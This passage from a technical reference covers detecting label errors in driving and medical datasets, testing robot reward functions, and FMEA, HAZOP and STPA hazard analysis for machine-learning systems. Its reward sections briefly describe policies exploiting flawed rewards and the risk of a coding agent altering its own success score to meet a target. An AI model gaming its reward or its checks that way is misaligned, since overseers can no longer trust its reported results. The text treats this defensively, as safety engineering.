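Separate thresholds allow for a model that is more confident about some classes than others. If the threshold is 0.8 for dogs and 0.6 for foxes, an image labelled "fox" is suspect when the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, but not when it gives 0.7. The method can also reveal class definitions that overlap. In ImageNet, it estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the label "projectile", a broader class that includes missiles.

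The theory assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class and not on the image. The earlier example of 10,000 pedestrians, 200 of them unlabelled, shows what happens when this assumption is false. Suppose that every pedestrian is clearly recognisable as a person and that the model has learned exactly how often each kind of patch has a person label.

| | Model's probability of "person" for the unlabelled people | Threshold | Flagged |
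|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators skip people at random | 98% | 98% | 200 of 200 |
| Annotators skip only partly hidden people | 60% | 98.8% | 0 of 200 |

In the second case, the many people in plain view raise the threshold far above any value the partly hidden people can reach. A real model's predictions scatter around these values, so the contrast would be less extreme. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) gives some evidence of the problem in practice. It found that the errors flagged by confident learning in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, did not match the ones people recognised.

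Reviewers' time is the scarce resource in medicine. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, therefore rank labels by how likely they are to be wrong and how easy they are to settle. For an image with a single label *y*, the score is

$$\Phi = -\log p(y) - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{c} p(c)\log p(c)$$

The first term is large when the model gives the existing label a low probability. *H*, the entropy, is large when the model is undecided between the classes *c*. Take three chest X-rays labelled as clear:

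| Model's probability that the lung is not clear | First term | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.00 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

Reviewers start with the highest-scoring example and add opinions until one label has a majority, then move on to the next until the budget runs out. The model can learn from the corrected labels along the way. A simulation tested this on images that already had several opinions. In a set of 26,600 chest X-rays with 12.7% wrong labels, using a standard network to choose images brought the labels to 90% correct with a third of the opinions that random selection needed. The best results were about four times as efficient as random selection.

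This ranking puts ambiguous images after obvious mistakes because the ambiguous ones take several opinions to settle. That can delay the review of safety-critical cases, since images of half-hidden pedestrians are often ambiguous. The reviewed labels also contain far more errors than the rest, so estimating the overall error rate still requires a random sample.

Test labels need checking as much as training labels do. In one experiment by Bernhardt and colleagues, 40% of the test labels were wrong, and two classifiers scored 46.5% and 45.9%. Against correct labels, the first scored 65.8% and the second 69.9%, so the wrong labels had made the worse classifier look better.

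### Searching for missing boxes

When annotators miss an object, there is no label to check, so reviewers usually run a detector on the images and look at the objects it finds where there is no box. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, tested this on pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images. They first had many annotators build careful reference labels. Among people at least 25 pixels high who were almost certainly pedestrians, the original labels had 330 missing or badly placed boxes. One detector could find at most 186 of these errors, and another at most 260. With looser criteria, the method missed up to 66% of the errors.

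In 2026, Penquitt and colleagues extended the test to four collections. Precision is the share of flagged places that contain a label error, and recall is the share of label errors that a method flags.

| Method | KITTI precision | KITTI recall | Cityscapes precision | Cityscapes recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every detection without a matching box | 1.8% | 100.0% | 1.5% | 99.6% |
| Rank those detections by the detector's confidence | 56.6% | 62.3% | 28.1% | 43.8% |
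| ObjectLab | 41.0% | 33.5% | 24.0% | 38.8% |
| MetaDetect | 51.2% | 15.9% | 24.1% | 33.5% |
| Loss inspection | 21.3% | 24.8% | 18.9% | 41.5% |

The last three are published methods designed to find label errors. Simple ranking by confidence gave a better balance than any of them on all four collections, though loss inspection used a different detector from the others. Suppose a collection like Cityscapes has 1,000 label errors. With the best method, reviewers would look at about 1,560 places, find 438 errors and miss 562. Reviewing every unmatched detection would find nearly all the errors, but reviewers would have to look at about 66,000 places.

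Even these results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the right answers to choose each method's cut-off. Earlier tests used artificial errors, on which such methods do well.

A detector that has learned to ignore the same people as the annotators is a poor tool for finding them. When the researchers scored detectors against KITTI's new labels instead of the original ones, YOLOv8-L, which they had trained on the original labels, fell from 74.7 to 26.7 points out of 100. Grounding DINO, a general detector that looks for whatever a text describes, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. The researchers suggest that the trained detectors had become biased towards the original data. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) reports that the reference detector's false predictions hurt both its own method and rival methods, and predicts that stronger detectors will solve this problem.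 But a stronger detector will not be enough if it learns from the same incomplete labels.

Reviewing the flagged places can also add new errors. In the 2025 study, Penquitt and colleagues asked 11 people a single question about each box, whether it showed a pedestrian. The answers introduced several hundred errors, and low-quality relabelling in general added more errors than it removed. The results were better when people answered two simpler questions, whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, but this doubled the number of answers.

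Showing reviewers a suggested class can strongly bias them towards it. For kitchen objects, Penquitt and colleagues found that showing the suggestion raised its share of the votes by 16.8 percentage points. A statistical correction reduced the bias only to 7.2 points, so it is better to hide the suggestion from at least some reviewers.

### References that do not depend on the annotators

All these checks rely on people or models looking at the same data, so a different kind of measurement is more likely to reveal a blind spot.

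For driving, a second sensor can be used to check camera labels. Lidar measures distances with its own light, so it can register a person in dark clothes whom annotators cannot see in a night-time photograph. Engineers compare the camera labels with objects in the lidar data and examine the mismatches. This check fails for a person behind a van, who is hidden from both sensors. It also fails if the annotators drew the lidar boxes with the photograph open beside them, because the two sets of labels are not independent.

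Annotators can check labels against later frames. A pedestrian hidden behind a van in one frame may step out two seconds later, and annotators can then trace the person's path back to the earlier frame. This method finds only people who eventually appear. Engineers can also stage scenes on a test track, where they know the position of every dummy, but they will stage only situations they have thought of.

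A biopsy can show whether a suspicious shadow is cancer, but doctors do not take biopsies at random. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and radiologists flag 80 patients, 40 of whom have it. The radiologists have missed 10 cancers. But if only the flagged patients get a biopsy, the records show 40 cancers, all correctly flagged, and the radiologists' labels appear to miss nothing.

If hospitals check every unflagged patient's health two years later, most of those 10 missed cancers will have become apparent. Some of the cancers they find will have started after the scan, though, and some patients will have moved away or died of something else. The outcome is also an unreliable reference if treatment has changed it, as with the blood pressure warnings.

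### Comparing a reward with experts' choices

Experts' choices between pairs of recordings can train a reward model, but they can also test any other reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced such a test, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Engineers calculate the total reward of each recording, with the discount factor they intend to use, and check whether the totals put each pair in the same order. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula as

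$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

*P* is the number of pairs that the reward and the experts rank the same way, and *Q* is the number they rank in opposite ways. *X*<sub>0</sub> is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and *Y*<sub>0</sub> is the number tied only in the experts' ranking. The result runs from −1 to 1. If the two agree on 8 of 10 pairs and there are no ties, it is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The robot reward models that ranked 72% to 77% of pick-and-place pairs correctly would score about 0.44 to 0.54 on this scale. On tool use, where they ranked 52% to 62% of pairs correctly, they would score about 0.04 to 0.24.

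*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) applied the coefficient to rewards learned by five methods on three simulated robot tasks, using the simulator's own reward in place of the experts. The scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.88, and they varied between tasks even for the same method. PEBBLE scored 0.88 on a running task but 0.35 on one where a humanoid had to stand. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence that a method will do well on another.

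The experts should not know which policy they are watching. RoboArena, the source of the recordings that Tian and colleagues used, hides this from its evaluators and also asks them to write down why they prefer one attempt. This helps engineers because the evaluators may mention something that the reward does not measure.

A reward can have a perfect coefficient and still be dangerous. The driving reward from an earlier section (25 for a safe arrival, −15 for hitting a pedestrian and an assumed 0 for staying parked) ranks the three outcomes correctly, so it scores 1, even though maximizing it can mean driving with a very high risk of hitting a pedestrian.

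Engineers can find this fault by also asking experts to compare risks, since the coefficient's definition covers mixtures of outcomes. Suppose they add a comparison between a parked car and a car that hits a pedestrian on one trip in ten. The second car's expected reward is 0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 15 = 21, which is higher than the parked car's, but any sensible expert prefers the parked car. With three pairs ranked correctly and one incorrectly, the coefficient falls to 0.5.

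In a larger test, the same mistake would barely lower the coefficient. One reversed pair in 100 gives a coefficient of 0.98, even if that pair involves a death. Engineers should therefore look at every reversed pair that involves harm, whatever the overall score.

### Breaking the total into its terms

When a reward ranks two recordings wrongly, its separate terms can show why. Suppose experts prefer a careful delivery run to a rushed one, but the reward does not:

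| Term | Careful run | Rushed run |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 80 | 95 |
| Smoothness | 10 | 6 |
| Closeness to people | −2 | −8 |
| Total | 88 | 93 |

The closeness term distinguishes the runs, but its weight is too low. Multiplying it by more than about 1.8 reverses their order. If the term had been −2 in both runs even though the robot nearly hit someone in the rushed one, changing the weight would not help. That would mean the sensor had missed the person or the formula measured the wrong thing.

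Engineers can also change only one thing in a recording, such as moving a simulated pedestrian one metre closer, and check that the right reward term falls. This test would catch a penalty with the wrong sign, like the apparent misprint in the delivery vehicle's published formula, but it cannot reveal a harm that has no term. Most learned reward models output a single number, so engineers cannot check separate terms, but they can still check how that number responds to the edit.

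### Testing with known failures

A reward also needs to be tested on recorded failures. For the zip-tie task in *ENPIRE*, Xiao and colleagues set targets for precision, recall and speed before a coding agent began to write the success check. They tested the check on held-out, labelled snapshots of successes and failures. The agent could study failures, but it could not train on these snapshots or change how the score was calculated. This restriction matters whenever software writes its own reward, because changing the score would be the easiest way to meet the target.

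A few minutes of recordings can't rule out a small but harmful error rate. If a check rejects all of 100 independent failures, it could still accept up to 3% of failures, by the 3/*n* rule. In the earlier example, a rate of 2% meant that about two thirds of early rewards went to failed attempts. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent failures, all rejected.

The choice of failures matters as much as their number. Tian and colleagues consider failures most informative when they are dangerous or people strongly dislike them, especially if the robot still seems to make progress. They doubt that altered recordings of successes can replace such failures, because shuffling the frames of a good attempt does not produce the mistakes a robot makes when it reacts to its surroundings. Simulated failures can add variety, but simulators get some of the physics wrong.

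### Training a policy to exploit the reward

Recorded failures come from policies that were not trained to exploit the reward, so they may not show what optimisation will do. To find out, engineers can train policies in simulation solely to maximise the reward, watch the highest-scoring behaviour, and fix any faults in the reward that it exploits. They then repeat the process with the new reward.

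Such a search is much more likely to reveal a rare scoring fault than inspecting ordinary behaviour is, because the candidates whose scores the fault inflates rank at the top.

Pan and colleagues in effect tried this check on nine flawed rewards. In the merging task, only the larger networks exploited the reward, so a check that used only smaller ones would have missed the fault. Engineers should therefore run the check with larger networks and longer training than they plan for the product. An exploit shows that the reward has a fault, but if the check finds none, a more capable policy may still find one later.

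The simulator also limits what the search can find. The search can find a policy that tricks the camera with glare or dirt only if the simulator includes them. Some of the exploits it finds will rely on faults in the simulator's physics, and fixing the reward will not remove those.

### A safety measure that training never used

Engineers can judge a policy by a measure separate from its reward, such as the smallest time to contact with any person or the number of times other drivers have to brake hard. They should define this measure before training begins and keep it out of the reward. If the reward keeps rising while the measure gets worse, the policy is probably exploiting the reward.

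The safety measure should also use different data from the penalty. If the delivery vehicle's sensors fail to detect an unsafe zone, both the penalty and any safety measure based on those sensors will be zero. In simulation, engineers can take the true position of each zone from the simulator's map. On the road, they need something like a roadside camera or reports from other drivers, and either will cover only part of what happens.

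Finally, a measure loses its independence if engineers use it repeatedly to choose between versions. The chosen version's result will tend to overstate its true safety, as happens when picking the highest reward among many candidates. The team therefore needs to test the chosen version on fresh scenarios and, if it fails, test the next version on another fresh set.

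## Failure mode and effects analysis of the labelling and reward step

No team has the resources to check every label and every reward term thoroughly, so each team has to decide which errors could do the most harm, which of them its existing checks would miss, and who should act on them. Engineers in many industries organise these decisions with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table with one row for each way something can go wrong.

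### How a process FMEA works

Perreault and Gallegos (2026), in *Analysis of Systemic Failures in Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, trace the method to a US military procedure of 1949 and find its basic logic unchanged since. Engineers originally used it to examine a product part by part. A process FMEA examines the steps by which people make the product:

1. List the steps of the process and what each one should achieve.
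2. For each step, list the ways it can fail, with their causes and effects.
3. Rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (how bad the effect is), occurrence (how often the failure happens) and detection (how likely existing checks are to miss it).
4. Multiply the three ratings into a risk priority number.
5. Starting with the highest numbers, choose a control for each failure and a person responsible for it.
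6. When the control is in place, rate the failure again.

A high detection rating is bad, because it means that the failure will probably go unnoticed. The risk priority number runs from 1 to 1,000:

$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

Suppose a worker on an assembly line can leave a wheel bolt loose. The wheel may come off (severity 10), the mistake happens now and then (occurrence 4), and inspectors often miss it (detection 7). Multiplying the three scores gives 280. The factory then buys a wrench that stops the line until the bolt is tight, which lowers occurrence to 2 and detection to 2, so the product falls to 40. Severity stays at 10 because a lost wheel is as dangerous as before. Perreault and Gallegos note that most controls likewise make a failure rarer, and that reducing its severity is usually harder.

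### The machine-learning version of 2025

In their first paper, Schmitt and colleagues treat model development as a production process whose output is the trained model. For each of the eleven steps listed in the first section of this reference, they name several possible failures, along with known remedies. They say that machine learning engineers typically know these remedies already but use them to repair a model whose performance has fallen short. The method is meant to make teams consider them in advance.

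The paper includes a template with four columns already filled in: the development step, the failure mode, its possible causes and the best practice that addresses them. The team adds the ratings, the recommended actions and an owner for each action. In a June 2025 presentation, recorded in Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, Paul Schmitt said the template offers at least one remedy for every cause and five or seven for some.

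To find failures, the team applies guide words, which are short prompts such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little", to each step. For the preprocessing step, the template links "missing" to poorly handled missing values, "incorrect" to wrong scaling of the data, and "too little" to inadequate feature engineering (the work of turning raw data into useful inputs). The suggested remedy for inadequate feature engineering is to document all transformations. Documentation helps engineers trace a fault but does not improve an inadequate feature, so a team should check that each suggested control acts on the cause of the failure.

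The paper discusses noisy labels under preprocessing, as an example of data cleaning. It recommends active label cleaning, a method by Bernhardt and colleagues that sends the most suspicious labels to reviewers first. The method works on existing labels, so it is little help when nobody has drawn a box around an object.

At the Torc event, co-author Krzysztof Pennar described the resulting gap. When a perception system fails, he said, engineers may conclude that they need better training data, although the data may have been right and the annotation systematically wrong. He expected the analysis to reveal such errors. With the 2025 list, it could do so only if someone raised labels under a heading meant for something else.

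The same three guide words produce useful rows once labels and rewards have a step of their own:

| Guide word | Labels | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No box around a half-hidden person | No term for people near the robot |
| Incorrect | A box smaller than the object | A penalty with the wrong sign |
| Too little | Too few audited labels of a rare kind | A penalty too small to change the route |

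### The steps added in 2026

*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt et al., 2026) adds two stages to the process. "Step Zero" covers defining the problem and analysing the hazards of the whole system, and "Step 5" covers building ground truth or reward signals. The paper illustrates both stages with an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot. It also introduces new criteria for severity, occurrence and detection, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous in machine learning.

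Step Zero matters for labels because the severity of a labelling error depends on how the data are used. A missing box around a pedestrian may lead to a death if the data train a truck's detector, but only to a wrong count if they train a program that counts shoppers. The presenters at the Torc event had already insisted that a hazard analysis come first, and one of them said that as a safety assessor he "wouldn't be happy" with an FMEA made without one. The 2026 version makes this analysis part of the process.

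The other new step is numbered to come directly after data validation, in the place preprocessing used to have. This position suits training-set labels. But a team that completes the analysis only once, before training, would miss later changes to the reward, as well as labels made after release, so it should reopen the table during tuning and again in service.

A missing bounding box shows why new rating criteria are needed. An engineer could rate the occurrence of missing boxes, of batches with missing boxes, or of crashes caused by them, and these frequencies can differ by many orders of magnitude. Detection could mean that a reviewer finds the missing box before training, or that the truck's other sensors detect the person on the road.

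Quality Digest, a trade publication, suggests basing the occurrence rating for AI in medical devices on validation results, so a model with 94% accuracy would have a failure rate of about 6%. This rule is practical for many faults but unsafe for errors in ground truth. If the validation labels share those errors, the errors will make their own occurrence rating too low.

Unlike factory assembly, training on a reward can select for faults, because it favours behaviour that the reward scores too highly. A scoring fault that is rare in ordinary behaviour can therefore be common in the trained policy. Engineers should rate how often the fault would affect a policy trained on the reward, not how often it affects ordinary behaviour.

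### A worksheet with three rows

The following rows and their ratings are illustrative. Severity is the worst plausible harm from the finished system, occurrence is the likelihood that the failure enters a batch of labels or a version of the reward, and detection is the likelihood that checks before training miss it.

| | Hidden pedestrians left unlabelled | Zone penalty set too low | Guideline changed midway |
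|---|---|---|---|
| System | Driverless truck | Delivery vehicle | Driverless truck |
| Cause | Annotators skip slow, difficult cases to meet quotas | Engineers chose the penalty on a single map | New rule includes people sitting on the road, but old labels stay |
| Effect | Detector misses a half-hidden person | Vehicle stays in unsafe zones too long and damages goods | Detector learns two contradictory rules |
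| First ratings | 10 × 6 × 8 = 480 | 6 × 7 × 5 = 210 | 10 × 5 × 6 = 300 |
| Control | Explicit rule, more time per image, separate audit of half-hidden people | Limit on time in zones for each mission, tests on new maps | Version number on every label, relabelling of older images |
| New ratings | 10 × 3 × 3 = 90 | 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 | 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 |

The first row has a detection rating of 8, even though the company already audits its labels, because a random audit is likely to miss this failure. In the earlier data set of 10,000 pedestrians, annotators skipped 200 of the 500 who were partly hidden. An audit of 300 pedestrians drawn at random would find about six missing boxes, or 2%. If the company accepts up to 3%, the batch passes about nine times out of ten. The audit finds errors but does not show that they all concern partly hidden pedestrians.

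An audit of 300 half-hidden people would find about 120 missing boxes, which no company would accept. A detection rating of 3 is reasonable only if the auditors find these people without relying on the existing boxes, for example by using lidar.

The zone penalty has a high occurrence rating because, as in the earlier example, a penalty tuned on one map can easily be too low on another. Its severity is 6 because the zones in this example damage goods, not people. If people worked in the zones, the same error would deserve a higher severity rating.

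Whether the truck's detector reports people sitting on the road can depend on when the guideline changes, even if every annotator follows the rules. Suppose annotators have finished 60% of the images when the new rule arrives, and sitting people appear equally often before and after. Then 60% of them have no box, and a model that learns from all the images gives even a clearly visible sitting person a probability of only 40%. With a decision threshold of 50%, the detector never reports one. If the rule arrives after 40% of the images, the learned probability is 60% and the detector reports the clearest cases.

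Controls can also create new failures. A higher zone penalty can cause needless detours, and relabelling can introduce new errors. Perreault and Gallegos therefore recommend treating each control as a new requirement and analysing it if it carries its own risks.

### Who takes part, and when a row is closed

FMEA standards call for a team from several disciplines. For labels, the team should include the person who wrote the guideline, an engineer who knows how the detector uses the boxes, a safety engineer with the results of the hazard analysis, and someone responsible for the test data. At least one annotator should also take part, since annotators know which images they skip when they are short of time. For a reward, the team needs the engineers who train the policy and someone who knows the real task, such as a dispatcher or a driver.

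Schmitt told the Torc audience that developers and safety assessors use different vocabularies and often misunderstand each other, and that his favourite benefit of the method was that it gives them a common language. If an outside company does the annotation, someone with authority over its contract also has to take part. Otherwise, the carmaker's worksheet may list "more time per image" as a control while the company is paid per image, and the engineer responsible for the action cannot carry it out.

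A row should stay open until testing or verification has proved the control effective, which is when Perreault and Gallegos say the final update comes. Before lowering the occurrence rating from 6 to 3, the team therefore needs to audit the half-hidden people in a batch labelled under the new rule. Adding a sentence to the guideline is not enough. If 300 independently drawn cases contain no missing box, the error rate for this group is probably below 1%.

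The team should check the zone penalty on complete missions, because an average can hide violations. If the vehicle stays within its limit on each of 300 independent missions, on maps not used for tuning, it probably exceeds the limit on fewer than 1% of such missions. For the guideline change, the team can search the training and test sets for labels with the old version number and should find none. It should also have someone relabel a sample under the new rule, because a version number shows which rule applied but not whether the annotator followed it.

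FMEA does not establish whether 1% is good enough. Bodo Seifert of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, another co-author, said at the event that the hazard analysis determines how strict the evidence must be, not FMEA. He gave the example of a target of ten failures per billion hours, from which engineers would have to work out how many wrong labels a set of images may contain. The calculation is difficult because the same number of wrong labels does far more harm when the errors are systematic.

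### What the product of the ratings hides

The ratings are ranks, so multiplying them can give very different risks the same score. Kolhar (2026), in *We know how to build smarter robots*, compares a catastrophic failure that is very rare and easy to detect (10 × 1 × 1) with a trivial one that is just as rare but undetectable (1 × 1 × 10), and both score 10. Kolhar, who tests humanoid robots at the manufacturer Figure AI, argues that engineers can use judgement to correct for this in conventional software, but that this is harder with neural networks because their failures depend on context.

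The worksheet has the same problem. The row on hidden pedestrians scores 90 once its control is applied. A row about annotators who often record the wrong colour for a pedestrian's coat would also score 90, with severity 2, occurrence 9 and detection 5. A manager who works through the list by score would give both rows the same attention.

Equal changes in the product can also represent unequal improvements. Suppose each step on the occurrence scale is a tenfold change in frequency. Lowering occurrence from 6 to 3 then makes a failure 1,000 times rarer but only halves the product. Lowering detection from 8 to 4 also halves the product, though it may only raise the share of errors that checks catch from 20% to 60%.

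Small disagreements between raters matter too. If colleagues differ by one point on both occurrence and detection, the first row's initial score of 480 could range from 350 to 630, and the guideline row's 300 could range from 200 to 420. Because these ranges overlap, the scores do not establish which row should be addressed first. The new score of 90 could range from 40 to 160, so a company with a threshold of 100 might close the row or keep working on it, depending on who rated it.

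Real worksheets show how badly the ranking can go wrong. Perreault and Gallegos examined entries from a large manufacturer of medical devices:

| Row | Ratings | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before the system overheats and shuts down | 8 × 5 × 5 = 200 | The row described how the system was meant to work and not a failure |
| AI that traces borders in live video | 10 × 3 × 3 = 90 | Nobody could judge detection before training the AI, and the project was delayed |
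| Controls for adjusting the image | 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 | The team called it a "paperwork exercise" |
| Image stabilisation too demanding for the processor | 8 × 5 × 1 = 40 | The team accepted the risk and had to correct the product after release |

The row with the lowest score described the problem that led to a correction in the field. The team gave it a detection rating of 1 because they trusted a test of extreme cases to reveal the problem, but the test did not. With a detection rating of 8, the row would have scored 320 and ranked first. The researchers chose these rows to illustrate known weaknesses, so the rows do not show how often such errors occur. But overconfidence in a test is an obvious danger when training and test labels share the same errors.

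The AI row had the same ratings as the worksheet's row on hidden pedestrians after its control was applied. The manufacturer's case had no preventive control, and the planned test could help only once engineers had trained the algorithm. A failure can therefore score 90 whether a team has brought it under control or has barely begun to study it.

The car industry has largely stopped multiplying the three ratings. Reliamag's *How to Perform FMEA* explains that the 2019 handbook of the American and German industry associations AIAG and VDA replaced the product with action priorities because the product had mathematical problems. Teams look up the combination of ratings in a table, which gives a high, medium or low priority for action. The 2025 paper by Schmitt and colleagues cites the handbook but keeps the risk priority number. A lookup table is better at ranking severe failures above trivial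 ones, but it uses the same three ratings, so it would not have corrected the manufacturer's misplaced trust in a test.

### Combined failures and ready-made lists

An FMEA considers failures one row at a time, but some of the worst label errors involve several failures at once. Suppose a team checks for missing boxes with a second annotator and a detector search, and estimates that each misses 30% of the errors. If the checks were independent, only 9% of the errors would get past both. But if the second annotator and the detector overlook mostly the same half-hidden people, close to 30% will. Two separate rows, each with an acceptable detection rating, would not show this overlap.

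A team can add a row for the shared cause, such as "all data sets use the same guideline", but only if someone thinks of it. The presenters at the Torc event described FMEA as a method that works upwards from individual failures. It needs to be used alongside methods that start with the accident and work down to the combinations of failures that could produce it.

A related weakness of ready-made lists is that they can be incomplete. Schmitt and colleagues suggest using their template as a checklist to make sure that a team has not left out a critical step, but a team could have completed all eleven steps of the original template without examining how its labels were made. Its developers did not claim that it was complete. They published it as open source, invited other companies to improve it, and expected every industry and perhaps every company to need its own version. The missing step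 was added a year later, which is evidence that this process can work but also a reason to expect further gaps.

A simple precaution is for the team to list failures from its own guideline and images before opening the template. The team can then use the template to find failures it missed, and is less likely to stop at the ones the template already lists.

Long lists also cause trouble because tired experts fill in rows without thinking. SAE International's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026), a technical standard, stresses that the result should be better designs and processes, "not forms or databases that are filled out". Perreault and Gallegos propose limiting the analysis to whatever is new to the organisation, unique in the world, or difficult because the team is applying something proven to changed conditions. Reusing a city data set for a highway truck would count as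 difficult. They write that companies have tried their approach with positive results, but leave those results to a future paper.

Automation may reduce the labour. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to use AI for FMEA, because the usual procedure depends on manual work, documents and individual experts. In *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (2026), Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy had large language models draft such analyses from diagrams. The models could not reliably propose new detection measures, and people had to validate their drafts. The first limitation is a reason for caution with labels and rewards, because a team whose existing checks share a blind spot needs new ways of detecting errors.

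### Evidence that the added step helps

The case for a separate labelling and reward step rests mainly on reasoning from three claims: label and reward errors can cause harm, ordinary data validation misses many of them, and giving the step its own rows and owners makes it more likely that someone will look for them. All three are plausible, and earlier sections gave evidence for the first two. The third is about how teams behave, so only observing teams can confirm it.

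Schmitt and colleagues did not offer such observations in the 2025 paper and left a proof of concept to future work. Two months after the paper's publication, Schmitt told the Torc audience that it was "really conceptual". By then Torc had been applying the method to one of its own models for several months. They also listed benefits that are easier to accept, for example that the table documents what a team has considered, identifies the riskiest steps and provides evidence for a safety case. Pennar explained that a safety case needs to show how a component was developed as well as how it performed in tests. A completed FMEA can help show how it was developed. These benefits are for the people who build or assess a system, and they do not establish that the method reduces injuries.

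In 2026, Schmitt and colleagues called the method "proven" and "practice-driven", and used the vehicle and the humanoid robot to illustrate the safety benefits of the new steps. Applying the method to real systems is a considerable advance on a concept alone. An illustration can show that a team found an error using the method, but not that the team would have missed the error, or found it later, without the method.

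Independent evidence on related uses has the same limit. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied FMEA and another safety method to the development of text-to-image systems, including the processing of their data. The case study supports the idea that engineers can analyse data work this way, but it did not concern machines that can injure people, and it had no comparison group.

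Researchers could test FMEA directly on data sets whose errors are already known, such as the relabelled driving collections. They would give teams the original guideline and a sample of the images, but not the corrected labels. Half the teams would analyse the labelling step with an FMEA, and the others would spend the same number of hours on their usual data checks. The researchers would then compare the kinds of error each group identified. They could also correct the labels based on each group's findings, train a detector on each corrected version and count the pedestrians each detector misses.

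Such a trial would be expensive. It would need about 40 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if 60% of the teams with an FMEA and 30% of the others identified a certain kind of error. Companies could begin more cheaply by recording, for every label or reward error they find, the stage at which they found it and whether the worksheet already had a row for it. If most errors found in road tests had no row, the analysis is missing the failures that matter, and if they had a row with a low score, the ratings are wrong.

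## Other hazard analyses, and what standards and regulators ask for

An FMEA starts with a single failure and works upwards to its effects, so it is poor at finding accidents in which every part did what its designers intended. For example, a driverless truck can hit a man sitting on the road even though the annotators followed their guideline, the detector reproduced their labels and the brakes worked. Engineers have other methods for finding such cases, and researchers have adapted several to machine learning, but few developers use them early enough. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, write that practitioners seldom try to anticipate the hazards of systems with learned components.

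### Guide words for the learning process

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team looks for deviations from what designers intended. Chemical engineers developed the method in the 1970s. The team divides a plant into nodes, such as pipes, and combines a guide word with something that happens at each node. For example, "no" and "flow" give the deviation "no flow". The team then looks for the deviation's causes, consequences and possible remedies.

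Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, adapted the method and called the result HILLS. They tried it on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. HILLS examines the whole vehicle, then the development of its learned components, and finally the layers inside the neural network. At the level of the vehicle, the team can see that a misclassified object may cause a crash, but not why the network misclassified it. For that, it has to look at development, where labelling is a node of its own:

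| Deviation | Cause | Effect | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | A person makes a mistake | Low prediction accuracy | Sanity check of the ground truth, minimum accuracy for critical objects |
| "Incapable" label | The data are incomplete | Low prediction accuracy | The same two |

The researchers call low accuracy a latent hazard, because it harms nobody until the vehicle acts on a prediction. They added the guide word "incapable" for data that annotators cannot label. This guide word would also be useful for chest scans, because the team would have to decide what annotators should do when an image does not contain the answer.

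The effect column is the weak point, because measured accuracy stays high if the test labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels. A team would do better to record what happens in the water, such as the vehicle hitting the dock.

HILLS can link causes at different levels in a Bayesian network, a diagram of events with a probability for each connection. The paper's probabilities are only illustrative, and the researchers consider the practical use of such a network an open problem.

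Their project also used reinforcement learning to plan the vehicle's movements, but the paper analyses only the camera system, so it has no node for rewards. One would be easy to add, with "less penalty" covering the delivery vehicle that takes a forbidden shortcut and "more penalty" covering the one that makes needless detours.

### Analysing a data set before it exists

HILLS includes labelling as something people do to data they already have. Carter, Chan and colleagues, who work on aviation for the US Army, want the analysis to begin earlier. Their paper *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (Journal of System Safety, 2023) proposes a "data hazard analysis" that a team carries out before choosing its data sources.

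They object that the usual checks count how often each attribute occurs in a data set without considering what happens if it is missing. If a truck developer's recordings contain no overturned trailers and no purple cars, a count treats the two gaps alike, although only the missing trailers are likely to matter for safety.

The proposed analysis starts from the hazards of the whole system, the data requirements and the plan for data sources. For each attribute, source or signal, the team asks how it could be missing or wrong and how that would affect the trained model. The analysis can take the form of an FMEA. Carter and colleagues suggest an existing list of 1,469 ways computer vision can go wrong as a starting point. If the finished data set still lacks a critical case, developers can create synthetic examples or add a safeguard elsewhere in the system. They should report any remaining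 gap to the certification authority.

A data hazard analysis can identify the cases whose labels matter most, which would give auditors the list of groups they need to sample separately. It cannot find wrong labels, because it is done before the data are collected.

The proposal is less useful for rewards. For reinforcement learning, Carter and colleagues suggest analysing the training scenarios instead of the data, and they do not mention the reward function. An analyst could therefore confirm that a simulator contains cyclists but miss that the reward gives the agent no reason to avoid them. Carter and colleagues published the idea to start a discussion and did not test whether it finds hazards that other checks miss.

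### Accidents as failures of control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) begins with the accident. The engineer Nancy Leveson based it on the view that accidents result from inadequate control, whether or not a component breaks. A controller acts on some process and receives feedback about its state. In the truck, the driving software applies the brakes and the sensors measure how the truck responds. The analysis has five steps:

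1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, with its actions and feedback.
3. Find the control actions that would be unsafe in some situation.
4. Work out why each of them might occur.
5. Write safety requirements that prevent them.

In step 3, the team considers four ways an action can be unsafe. The table shows them for the truck's brakes and for two people who also control something: the manager who sets labelling rules and the engineer who writes a reward.

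| | Braking | Labelling rules | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
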